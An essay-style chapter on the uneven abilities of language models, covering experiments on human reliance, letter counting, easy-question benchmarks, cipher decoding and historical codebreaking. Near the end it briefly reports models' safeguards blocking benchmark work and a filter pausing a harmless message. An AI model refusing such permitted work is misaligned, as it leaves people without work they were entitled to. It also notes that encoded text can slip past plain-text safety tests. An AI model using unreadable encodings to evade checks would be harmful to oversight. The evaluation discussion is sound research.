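The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They first circulated the results in September 2023, and the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half worked on developing and marketing a new shoe. In this group, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster, and graders scored their answers about 30% higher.

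The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands could grow most. The right answer depended on details in interview notes that GPT-4 tended to miss, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed. Of those working without AI, 84.5% made the right recommendation, compared with 70.6% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and instruction in writing prompts. Graders found the recommendations made with AI more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

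This shows that skilled people can rely on a model for a task in their own field that the model does badly. It does not show how often that happens, because the researchers revised this one task repeatedly until GPT-4 struggled with it. They also did not ask the consultants how hard they thought the task would be for AI, so the cause may have been persuasive writing or haste instead of human projection. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model can bring any task within reach. GPT-4's weaknesses in 2023 are now mainly of historical interest.

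### An experiment that found no significant effect

If people project human difficulty onto AI, they should be more reluctant to use a tool that fails at easy tasks than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this at Microsoft Research with 577 American adults and found no significant difference (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026).

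Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complex ones with forks. The researchers controlled the errors so that each participant saw one, three or five failures, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success earned 50 cents. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and got to use the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is what the chance is worth to the participant, so someone who expects to succeed half the time should bid about 25 cents.

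More errors led to lower bids. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result conflicts with the earlier findings less than it seems to. In the ChatGPT experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered people's estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. With a 50-cent reward, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could well have missed an effect that small. The small difference they observed was in the expected direction. In a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, easy errors also hurt its ratings significantly more than hard ones did.

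Anthis and colleagues propose another explanation, which separates how well a tool matches people's expectations from how easily people can tell what it can do. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it is good for. In the researchers' experiment, all the errors fell at one end of the complexity range, and participants saw a summary of the results before bidding. Someone who noticed the pattern could bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones, which would leave the average bid about the same. Dewey's users saw two strange mistakes and had no such pattern to learn. The researchers suggest testing this explanation by making errors depend on something harder to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

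The diagrams may also have differed too little in difficulty to matter. Nearly everyone solved the easiest mathematics problems and nearly everyone failed the hardest, whereas most adults could presumably draw even the most complex of these diagrams if they took more time. Participants also had to write the prompts themselves, so their bids depended partly on how confident they were in their own prompting.

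People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did respond strongly to easy errors. Those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on hard ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result is replicated, human projection may weaken as people become familiar with AI, as Rambachan also suggested to MIT in 2024.

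### Professional evaluators and newer models

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public, and the consultants were experts in business, not in testing AI. Professional evaluators know that models are uneven, and they see far more than one or ten results. But the participants who assigned 60 problems also saw many results, and a third of those who worked with Morgan still gave the AI every problem. Those participants got feedback on both kinds of problem, whereas an evaluator who uses a safe test to judge a dangerous task may never find out how the model would have done on the dangerous task.

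Some evidence suggests that expert judgements of difficulty are useful. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and people rated how difficult each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the predictions that people rated easier. This suggests that the difficulty people perceive is still relevant to newer models, at least within a single kind of task. But rating a question's difficulty differs from forecasting whether a model will answer it correctly, and experts' forecasts about AI in biology and mathematics test that skill more directly.

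Benchmark designers have to make such forecasts too, and a wrong guess can waste a lot of time and money. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) studies how well a model's score on a task can be predicted from a written description of the task.

Another option is to ask the model to predict its own performance. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of success, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, except among the Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. In *SciPredict*, people's difficulty ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings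 did.

The age of the models affects some of these findings more than others. ChatGPT 3.5's flat record on school mathematics describes a system from 2023, and current models would probably make too few mistakes on those 414 problems to show a pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux warn against treating this result as a general fact about AI. Their findings about people's expectations could still hold for newer models, because participants formed most of those expectations before seeing ChatGPT solve any problems. The diagram experiment depends even less on any particular model, since the researchers chose where the errors would occur.

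## Tasks that people find trivial

The best-known failure of AI on an easy task is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The word has three, but until recently language models confidently gave other numbers. In the prediction experiments, people treated failure on an easy task as stronger evidence against an AI than failure on a hard one. Whether they are right depends on what caused the failure.

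### Counting letters

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and gives the model a number for each one. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds tokens from the chunks that occur most often in a large body of text, so common words need few tokens and unusual strings need more (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). English text averages about 3.2 characters per token and random strings about 1.9, according to *SyntaxBench* (2026). Rare symbols cause other problems, which matter for ciphers. Companies also split text differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok split it into five.

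A person can count the r's in a written word by looking at them. A language model receives the word as a few numbers and must have learned which letters each number stands for, much as someone who hears a word must know its spelling to count its letters.

This makes the task harder, but it doesn't make it impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that letter counts simply add up across tokens:

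r's in the text = r's in token 1 + r's in token 2 + … + r's in token n

If the tokens are "str", "aw" and "berry", they contain 1, 0 and 2 r's. A model has a limited number of tokens, so in principle it could store the letter counts for each one and add them. Tokenization therefore only partly explains errors in counting letters. The model must also have learned the counts and how to add them, and ordinary text gives it little practice at either. Some small models seem not to have learned this at all. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models and found accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same count almost every time, usually 1.

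The most advanced models now answer the strawberry question correctly when someone asks it directly. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini making mistakes in November 2025 on small variations, such as a "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. It also presents evidence that companies trained recent models on the strawberry question. If so, a correct answer to that question is weak evidence that a model can count letters, and an evaluator would learn more from a made-up word. The mistakes are a few examples from people trying to trip the models up, so they do not give a failure rate, and the models are a year old. A model can also avoid the problem by writing the word out one letter at a time before it answers, or by running code.

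### Easy questions in general

Letter counting is an unusual task, and models' trouble with it has a special cause. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in several families of models. Unlike in the ChatGPT experiment on school mathematics, questions that were easier for people were also easier for the models. But there was no range of easy questions that the larger and more heavily trained models answered without error, so a user could not pick a level of difficulty below which it was safe to stop checking.

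Those models are long out of date. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that tests whether current models are reliable on easy questions. The name contrasts with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The benchmark has 544 questions, 316 with images and 228 with text alone. One shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

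The researchers started from social-media posts that showed new models making silly mistakes. They added questions from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams to make a trial set of 500, which they sorted into 23 basic skills. Then they wrote new questions, called seeds, that no model could have seen. Each seed had to test one skill, be easy to explain and need no expertise. It also had to have "shock value", meaning that failure by a leading model would look absurd.

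Finally, five models tried each seed four times in May and June 2026, and the researchers kept only the seeds that at least one model got wrong at least once. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1. This left 321 seeds, and the finished exam has 136 families of four questions. Each family contains a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

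Kelly and colleagues then tested 18 models, and the five best scored as follows.

| What counts as success | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| Answering one question correctly on a single try | 96–98% |
| Solving a family at least once in four tries | 100% |
| Answering all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries | 85.8% on average (80.5–92.4%) |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the strictest measure, at 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2, which Mollick found almost as good as most human experts, scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

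The strict score is lower partly because it requires all 16 answers to be correct. If a model got each answer right 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would answer all 16 correctly in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The leading models did far better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families, which an evaluator can find by repeating and varying the questions. The 100% score probably overstates their ability, because a model that guesses among three plausible counts will be right at least once in four tries about 80% of the time.

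Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%. Since 58% of the questions include an image, errors were at least about twice as likely on those questions as on text-only ones. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Perception was one of Moravec's original examples, and it is still a weakness here, though a much smaller one than in 1988.

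### How choosing failures affects the score

The researchers chose exam questions that some model had already failed, so the exam does not measure how often models get easy questions wrong in general. Narayanan raises this objection to the evidence for Moravec's paradox, and such selection can have a large effect. Suppose a model errs 0.1% of the time on each of 9,800 simple questions and 20% of the time on each of another 200. Its overall error rate is about 0.5%. If an examiner asks each question four times and keeps only those the model missed at least once, about 157 will remain, and the model will get about 15% of them wrong on a retest.

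The effect is probably weaker for the newest models, since the questions were selected based on older models' errors. A question also needed only one error in 20 tries to be included. If all five models had a 5% chance of error on each try, a question had a 64% chance of meeting that threshold. Many seed questions may therefore reflect occasional slips rather than regular failures.

The choice of models could also affect the ranking, because four of the five came from Google and Anthropic. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the exam is somewhat harder for those two companies' models, which may explain part of OpenAI's lead.

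The researchers also chose questions that people get right. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The exam therefore favors people in two ways, yet the leading models still beat the raters' average on a single attempt. The raters' 90.8% is not comparable with the models' 85.8%, which comes from the much stricter measure. If a person was right 90.8% of the time and made mistakes at random, they would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes are not entirely random, so the true figure would probably be higher, but few people would get a perfect score.

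The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's slips. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* warns that researchers often assume a "simple" task is easy for people and seldom check. Bending a wire into a hook, for instance, is surprisingly hard to think of.

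SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday trick questions, has a human score of 83.7%, based on only nine people. The owners of its website have crossed out their earlier statement that people beat every model tested, including a Claude Fable model that scored 81.9%.

A better way to choose easy questions is to confirm that people can answer them and ignore how models perform. *HumanSightBench* (2026) takes this approach with 2,876 questions about images, in categories such as reading text and tracking objects, and still finds consistent weaknesses in models. Models' visual errors in Humanity's First Exam are therefore unlikely to result only from searching for questions that models fail.

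Question selection will matter more if the exam changes over time. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is running a contest until December 15, 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If new questions that models fail keep replacing the ones they solve, scores could stay below 100% even as such failures become very rare.

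### A model that fails only the easy puzzles

A system that can do a hard version of a task may be unable to do the easy version, though people may assume otherwise. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model like this to solve the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order.

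Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a line of tokens, with 16 for the starting board, one for each move and a full stop at the end. An ordinary algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled boards to produce these lines. Bhatia then trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next token in them, using no other text.

On 3,000 new boards, the model matched the algorithm's moves exactly on 2,996. It solved two of the other four with different moves and failed the last two. It could not have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already in order, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its probabilities were no help in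 spotting these errors.

The reason is that only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training examples would probably include none. A puzzle gets easier for a person as fewer moves remain, but its difficulty for this model depends on how closely the board resembles the ones in its training data.

An evaluator who tested the model on the easiest board would see it fail very confidently. If the evaluator then used a rule-out argument to predict that the model would also fail on scrambled boards, that prediction would be wrong about 99.9% of the time.

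This experiment cannot show why large language models fail at any particular easy task, because they learn from much more varied data. It does show that such failures can have an ordinary explanation. Something similar may happen with text, since people seldom write down what everyone finds obvious.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and anxiety can make a competent student perform badly. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarizes Firestone's conditions for a fair comparison: the machine is given human limits, people are given the machine's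 limits, and the task is suited to whoever is doing it.

Giving people limits similar to a machine's can change how they compare with language models. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, people answered questions about short statements reasonably well when they could look back and forth between the statement and the question. When the researchers made rereading harder, people's accuracy fell below that of several language models. o1-mini and GPT-5 made no errors.

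In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that AI researchers readily suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, but seldom that it has failed despite competence. The paper describes two forms of this bias.

"Auxiliary oversight" is the mistake of assuming that a failed test always shows a lack of the ability it was meant to measure. A model may fail because the test also requires some other ability. For example, researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or they can check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because the model does not have to state a judgement about grammar. A model may also have too little computation to reach the answer. One model chose the wrong word in a sentence about glow sticks and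 jars after a few internal steps, but the right word after more. Something else the model has learned may also interfere, as when memorized sums get in the way of a general method for addition.

The other bias is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real ability if it does not solve a problem as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model's method should be general but need not resemble a person's. A model that has learned its own general way of adding is competent at addition, while one that looks up sums in a huge table is not, because it cannot handle sums that aren't in it.

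Bhatia's model failed on a nearly finished board, which is good evidence that it never learned a fully general method, but no evidence that it can't solve scrambled boards. People who disagree about whether such a model "really" understands the puzzle may still agree about what it can do.

It is harder to decide which demands are extra, because someone defending a model could blame any failure on an extra demand. Researchers have had this dispute over puzzles that ask how one string of letters relates to another. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the puzzles with altered alphabets, which people could still solve but GPT models found much harder. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Mitchell took this as a sign that the models may lack broad reasoning and as a reason to be careful about trusting them. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which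 the models did badly without software to help. The models might therefore have failed because of the counting, even if they could reason by analogy.

Millière and Rathkopf would settle such disputes by looking inside the model to see whether the mechanism behind its successes also caused the failure. Evaluators can often run a simpler test by removing the suspected obstacle. For example, they can put spaces between the letters of "strawberry" or give the model a tool for counting. If the model then succeeds, the original failure was an elicitation problem. If it still fails after several such changes, it is much more likely to lack the ability.

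### Unreliability as a limit on use

A customer who needs a correct answer gains little from learning that the model was competent but performed badly. On this view, unreliability on simple tasks is itself a limit on what a model can do. Kelly and colleagues argue that people can use models for many automated, urgent or critical tasks only if they are very confident the models will not fail. Errors that appear on some versions of an easy task but not others are hard to plan around.

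Small error rates also add up. Rojas notes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most jobs that have many steps. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls below half after 17 steps at 96% and after 35 steps at 98%. This calculation is too pessimistic for real work, because most steps in a job were not chosen because a model had failed at them, and a model can check its work and correct mistakes. But it shows why an evaluator should not treat 97% accuracy on a task as if the model could simply do it.

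Some people take simple failures as evidence that AI needs new ideas, not just larger models, to reach general intelligence. The forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* draws this conclusion, describing how every version of GPT up to GPT-4o failed to follow instructions such as asking only one question at a time. Later models have solved famous problems in mathematics while still making some elementary mistakes. This does not refute the post, but it shows that such mistakes were a poor guide to how well AI would do on hard problems.

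Unreliability matters more when errors have worse consequences. An airline that lets a model change passengers' bookings is harmed by every mistake, so it should care about the strict score on all 16 answers. A hacker who can easily repeat an attack, and can tell when it has worked, needs only one success. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success, so an evaluator assessing that danger should count the best of many tries.

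## Ciphers and unusual text encodings

Models have read some encrypted messages almost perfectly and failed on others that are no more complicated. Encrypted text looks like gibberish to people, so they would expect reading it to be much harder for a model than counting coffee mugs.

A shift cipher is a simple form of encryption that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "ecv". Decoding moves each letter back by the same amount. A person who knows the rule would find the two shifts about equally hard to decode, or the shift of 2 slightly quicker because it takes less counting. But the shift of 13 was far easier for the language models of 2023.

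### Common and rare shifts

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, encrypted 100 sentences from a news site with every shift from 1 to 25 and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. Each prompt stated the shift and gave an example. The models decoded the following shares of sentences exactly right.

| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% |
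| 3 | 0% | 76% |
| 13 | 21% | about 50% |
| Any other | 0% | under 3% |

Complexity cannot explain these results. Every shift requires the same kind of calculation. If the amount of counting affected difficulty, a shift of 2 would be easier than a shift of 13, and its score would fall between the scores for shifts of 1 and 3.

Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the internet. A shift of 1 is the obvious example for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and forum users use 13 to hide puzzle answers and plot spoilers. In a large sample of web text, McCoy and colleagues found a shift of 13 about 60 times as often as a shift of 2. A model that has seen many examples of one shift can learn what letters and common words become under it without learning a rule that works for every shift.

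GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, so trouble with spelling, which contributes to errors in letter counting, does not explain the results either.

A sorting test also supports the frequency explanation. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in web text as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% respectively, so reversing an order was not difficult in itself.

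GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 was the most common in the sample. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents than the sample, such as more tutorials on ciphers and fewer forum posts.

Accuracy also depended on the content of the message. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in a jumbled order. Its wrong answers were often fluent. For example, when one sentence encrypted with a shift of 12 said that something was not exactly planned from the beginning, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

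McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable answer to an encrypted message means finding the one that maximizes

P(encrypted text | answer) × P(answer)

Only one answer fits a shift cipher, so the answer's frequency in ordinary text, P(answer), should make no difference. But a model that is slightly unsure about the letters will consider several candidates. Suppose the letters favor the correct word, which is rare, over a common one by 9 to 1, but the common word appears 100 times as often. The combined odds are then 100 to 9, or about 11 to 1, in favor of the wrong word.

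The researchers used simple prompts and claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models cannot do the harder ones. An evaluator who ignored that distinction would have badly underestimated GPT-4.

### Memory and reasoning in the same answer

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested how writing out its reasoning affects GPT-4's ability to decode shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They gave it encrypted seven-letter strings, some common words and others nonsense. With a plain prompt, it got none right at most shifts. When the prompt told it to decode one letter at a time and write down each step, its average accuracy rose to 32%. When they replaced the letters with numbers, which made the task simple arithmetic, its score was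 nearly perfect. GPT-4 therefore had the reasoning ability the cipher required but could not apply it reliably to letters.

The researchers then separated three influences on GPT-4's accuracy. One was the probability of the answer, since accuracy ranged from 26% for the least likely strings to 70% for common words. Another was memorization, which showed up as a jump in accuracy at the familiar shift of 13. The third was the number of steps. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered at the largest shifts, because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. The number of steps needed for each letter at a shift of n is therefore

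min(n, 26 − n)

If each step had a 1% chance of error, for example, the chance of decoding all seven letters correctly would be 0.99 to the power of 7 × min(n, 26 − n). That is 93% at a shift of 1 or 25, 43% at 12 and 40% at 13. A model that relied only on step-by-step reasoning would do worst at 13, so GPT-4's jump there is good evidence of memorization. In a statistical analysis, all three influences had clear effects on accuracy.

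GPT-4's answers did not always follow from its written steps. For common words at a shift of 13, it wrote at least one wrong letter in its steps but still gave the right word in 55 of 100 cases. At a shift of 4, this happened in 34 cases with common words and in only one with nonsense strings. The opposite error also occurred, in which a model correctly works out the letters S, T, A and Z but answers "stay" because that is a real word.

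Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combined memorization with error-prone reasoning. How hard a cipher is for humans was therefore some guide to GPT-4's performance, because longer calculations produced more errors. But someone who knew only the number of steps would have predicted the wrong result for the most common cipher on the internet.

### Later models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that this greatly reduced the effect of training frequency. On ordinary sentences, o1 did about as well at the rarer shift of 12 as at 13. It did worse at 12 when the sentences were less probable, and it also wrote much more hidden reasoning for that shift. Its accuracy still depended heavily on the message, from 47% for the least probable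 sentences to 92% for the most probable.

Decoding and encoding can also differ in ways that would surprise a person. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o on both, using ordinary English words.

| Shift | Decoding | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 64% |
| 6 | 80% | 0% |
| 9 | 68% | 0% |

GPT-4o wrote out the letter substitutions when it decoded a message but not when it encoded one, which probably explains much of the difference. But when the researchers asked it to write a table of the substitutions before answering, it got only 10% of the answers right at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9, even though nearly all of its tables were correct.

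Musawi and Lu attribute the advantage at a shift of 3 to contamination, which usually means that test material has appeared in a model's training data. But more practice with that shift could explain the advantage even if the model had seen none of the test messages.

Newer models decode common ciphers easily. For *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several of them a message encrypted with a shift of 13 in April 2026, without saying what it was. Fast versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek replied correctly, as did Gemini 3 Pro. The test used one message in the most familiar cipher, so it does not show whether those models handle rare shifts equally well. A model that can run code can decode any shift with a program of a few lines.

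### Byzantine musical notation

Training frequency does not explain every surprising result. Computers store text using Unicode, a standard that assigns each character a number, such as 97 for "a". In *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?*, Finke (2025) encrypted messages by adding a fixed offset to these numbers. A small offset turns letters into nearby characters, while a large one turns them into symbols from another script.

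Finke gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet six messages at each offset and asked it to decode them without writing out any reasoning. The prompt did not reveal the offset. Claude read messages with small offsets well, and its accuracy fell as the offset grew, as one would expect if it had learned only the common shifts. But its accuracy was nearly perfect at an offset of 118,784, which turns an English sentence into Byzantine musical symbols that almost nobody could read as English.

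Finke's explanation concerns tokens. These symbols are too rare to have tokens of their own, so the software splits each one into several. In a tokenizer that OpenAI has made public, the first three letters of the alphabet become:

- a: 43120, 223, 94
- b: 43120, 223, 95
- c: 43120, 223, 96

The first two tokens stay the same and the third rises by one with each letter, except at "m". A model that ignores the repeated pair has exactly one token for each letter, so reading the message is like reading English in an unfamiliar alphabet. An ordinary shift cipher is less regular, because the tokenizer may group several encrypted letters into one token, and the groups change with the shift.

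This explanation has several gaps. Token numbers are only labels, so their rising order cannot help a model directly. Finke calls the pattern only a vague hint. Anthropic has not published Claude's tokenizer, so nobody outside the company can confirm that it splits the symbols in the same way. Claude also failed when the offset was one or two higher, although GPT-4o could still read some messages when it was one higher.

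The explanation also doesn't show where a model would have learned to match these tokens with letters. One possible source is the extra-wide Latin capitals that sometimes appear in Chinese and Japanese text. Computers store each character as a series of bytes, and the last byte of these capitals runs through the same 26 values as the last byte of the musical symbols. A model could have learned the alphabet from the capitals and applied it to the musical symbols, but researchers would have to test this.

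Six messages per offset is a small sample, and the model dates from early 2025. But the ability was not unique to Claude, since Finke was following up an earlier report that several companies' models could read and write these symbols. An evaluator who ranked the ciphers by how strange they look, or by how often they appear online, would have mistakenly put this one near the bottom of the list to test.

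### Historical ciphers in 2026

Historical ciphers are usually harder than a shift cipher, which has only 25 possible shifts. A substitution cipher can use any reordering of the alphabet, which gives about 4 × 10²⁶ possibilities. Codebreakers narrow these down by counting symbols. In English, the most frequent symbol probably stands for E, and the rarest for Z, Q or X. Cipher makers knew this and used several symbols for common letters. Hiru News describes a letter from the Thirty Years' War with up to eight symbols for E. The cryptologist who worked on it, Waldispühl, needed software, trial and error, and knowledge of old German.

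In autumn 2026, people with little training in codebreaking began solving such ciphers with general-purpose models. Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Church had only a blurry scan from a 1969 army journal. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) notes that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, tasks that normally go to different specialists.

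The cipher went unsolved for 217 years, which makes it sound harder than it was. According to The Straits Times, the work could have taken weeks without digital tools. Church said that historians leave many such ciphers alone because they have more important problems. How long a puzzle goes unsolved depends partly on how many people try it. An evaluator who judged this cipher's difficulty from those 217 years would have overestimated how hard it was for people.

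Other ciphers were also solved quickly after long neglect or failure. OpenAI and Anthropic models helped decipher two messages that had gone unsolved for years, both encrypted with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Begeek's *Enigma : l’IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026) reports that the models did research and reproduced the machine's workings, and that only seven known messages remain unread.

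The best-documented case is a 1653 puzzle by the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart, made up of two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that the model found the answer in 44 minutes. Earlier codebreakers had looked for a cipher alphabet that matched numbers to letters. Claude noticed that the puzzle followed a set of 32 numbered petitions in Urquhart's book. The first number in each line picks out a word in the first petition, the second a word in the second petition, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II.

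In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, the security expert Schneier (2026) cites the result as an example of AI being good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. A reader of the post linked to a purported refutation, but the rule allows very little freedom, and a wrong one would be extremely unlikely to produce 64 letters of rhyming English. Anyone with a copy of the book can check the solution by counting words.

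Codebreaking suits persistent search because a correct answer is usually easy to recognize. A model can try hundreds of bad ideas and stop when readable text appears. Jaff and Church both credit persistence more than brilliance.

Individual successes are weak evidence of how often models fail, since people seldom publicize the ciphers they could not solve. Jaff had spent months trying other models without a verified solution, told Claude to avoid the hardest puzzles, and let it choose which one to work on. A list compiled in advance is better evidence. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the news agency AFP in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, The Straits Times reported. He expects some to remain unsolved for years because too little relevant data exists.

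### What one failure predicts

A few months before these successes, an experiment seemed to show that models were bad at substitution ciphers. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers asked a language model to decipher and translate encrypted text without telling it the language or the substitution. The model consistently guessed that Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts were in English. Its translations scored an average of 36 on a measure of how closely they matched the correct text, compared with 61 without encryption, and it achieved that 36 mainly by using the word meanings and examples in the prompt. The researchers concluded that language models were "far from capable" of solving such ciphers.

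That conclusion holds only for the conditions they tested. Someone who does not know the language cannot tell which letters should be common, so the usual method of counting symbols is much less useful. Old encrypted postcards also tend to use simple substitution ciphers, and *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (Antal, Pavuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 could do most of the work of reading and deciphering them with acceptable quality. An evaluator who generalized from the first test would have been wrong about the postcards, even though the two tasks sound almost the same.

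Failure is more informative when the tasks differ only in size. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find working attacks on cryptographic schemes, and counts a scheme as broken if either of two attempts succeeds. The second of its two tiers includes both full schemes and scaled-down versions at three levels of difficulty.

| Schemes broken | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM 5.2 |
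|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Every model did worse at each step from the easy versions to the full ones, so the designers' ranking of difficulty matched the models' results, at least on average. This gives some support to rule-out arguments that use a small version of a scheme to judge the full version. It gives much less support to those that use one kind of cipher to judge another, as GPT-4's scores at shifts of 1, 2 and 3 show.

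To test whether a model can read encoded text, evaluators should try many encodings, including some that seem impossible to read, both with and without letting the model write out its reasoning or use code. Safety tests that use only plain text can miss risks, because a model may understand text that its human testers cannot read.

Evaluators also need to distinguish failures from refusals. *CryptanalysisBench* could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work. A safety filter also paused Sweigart's harmless test message to Claude Opus 4.6. If an automatic grader marked such responses as wrong answers, the models with the strongest safeguards could appear the least capable.

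## Languages with little written text

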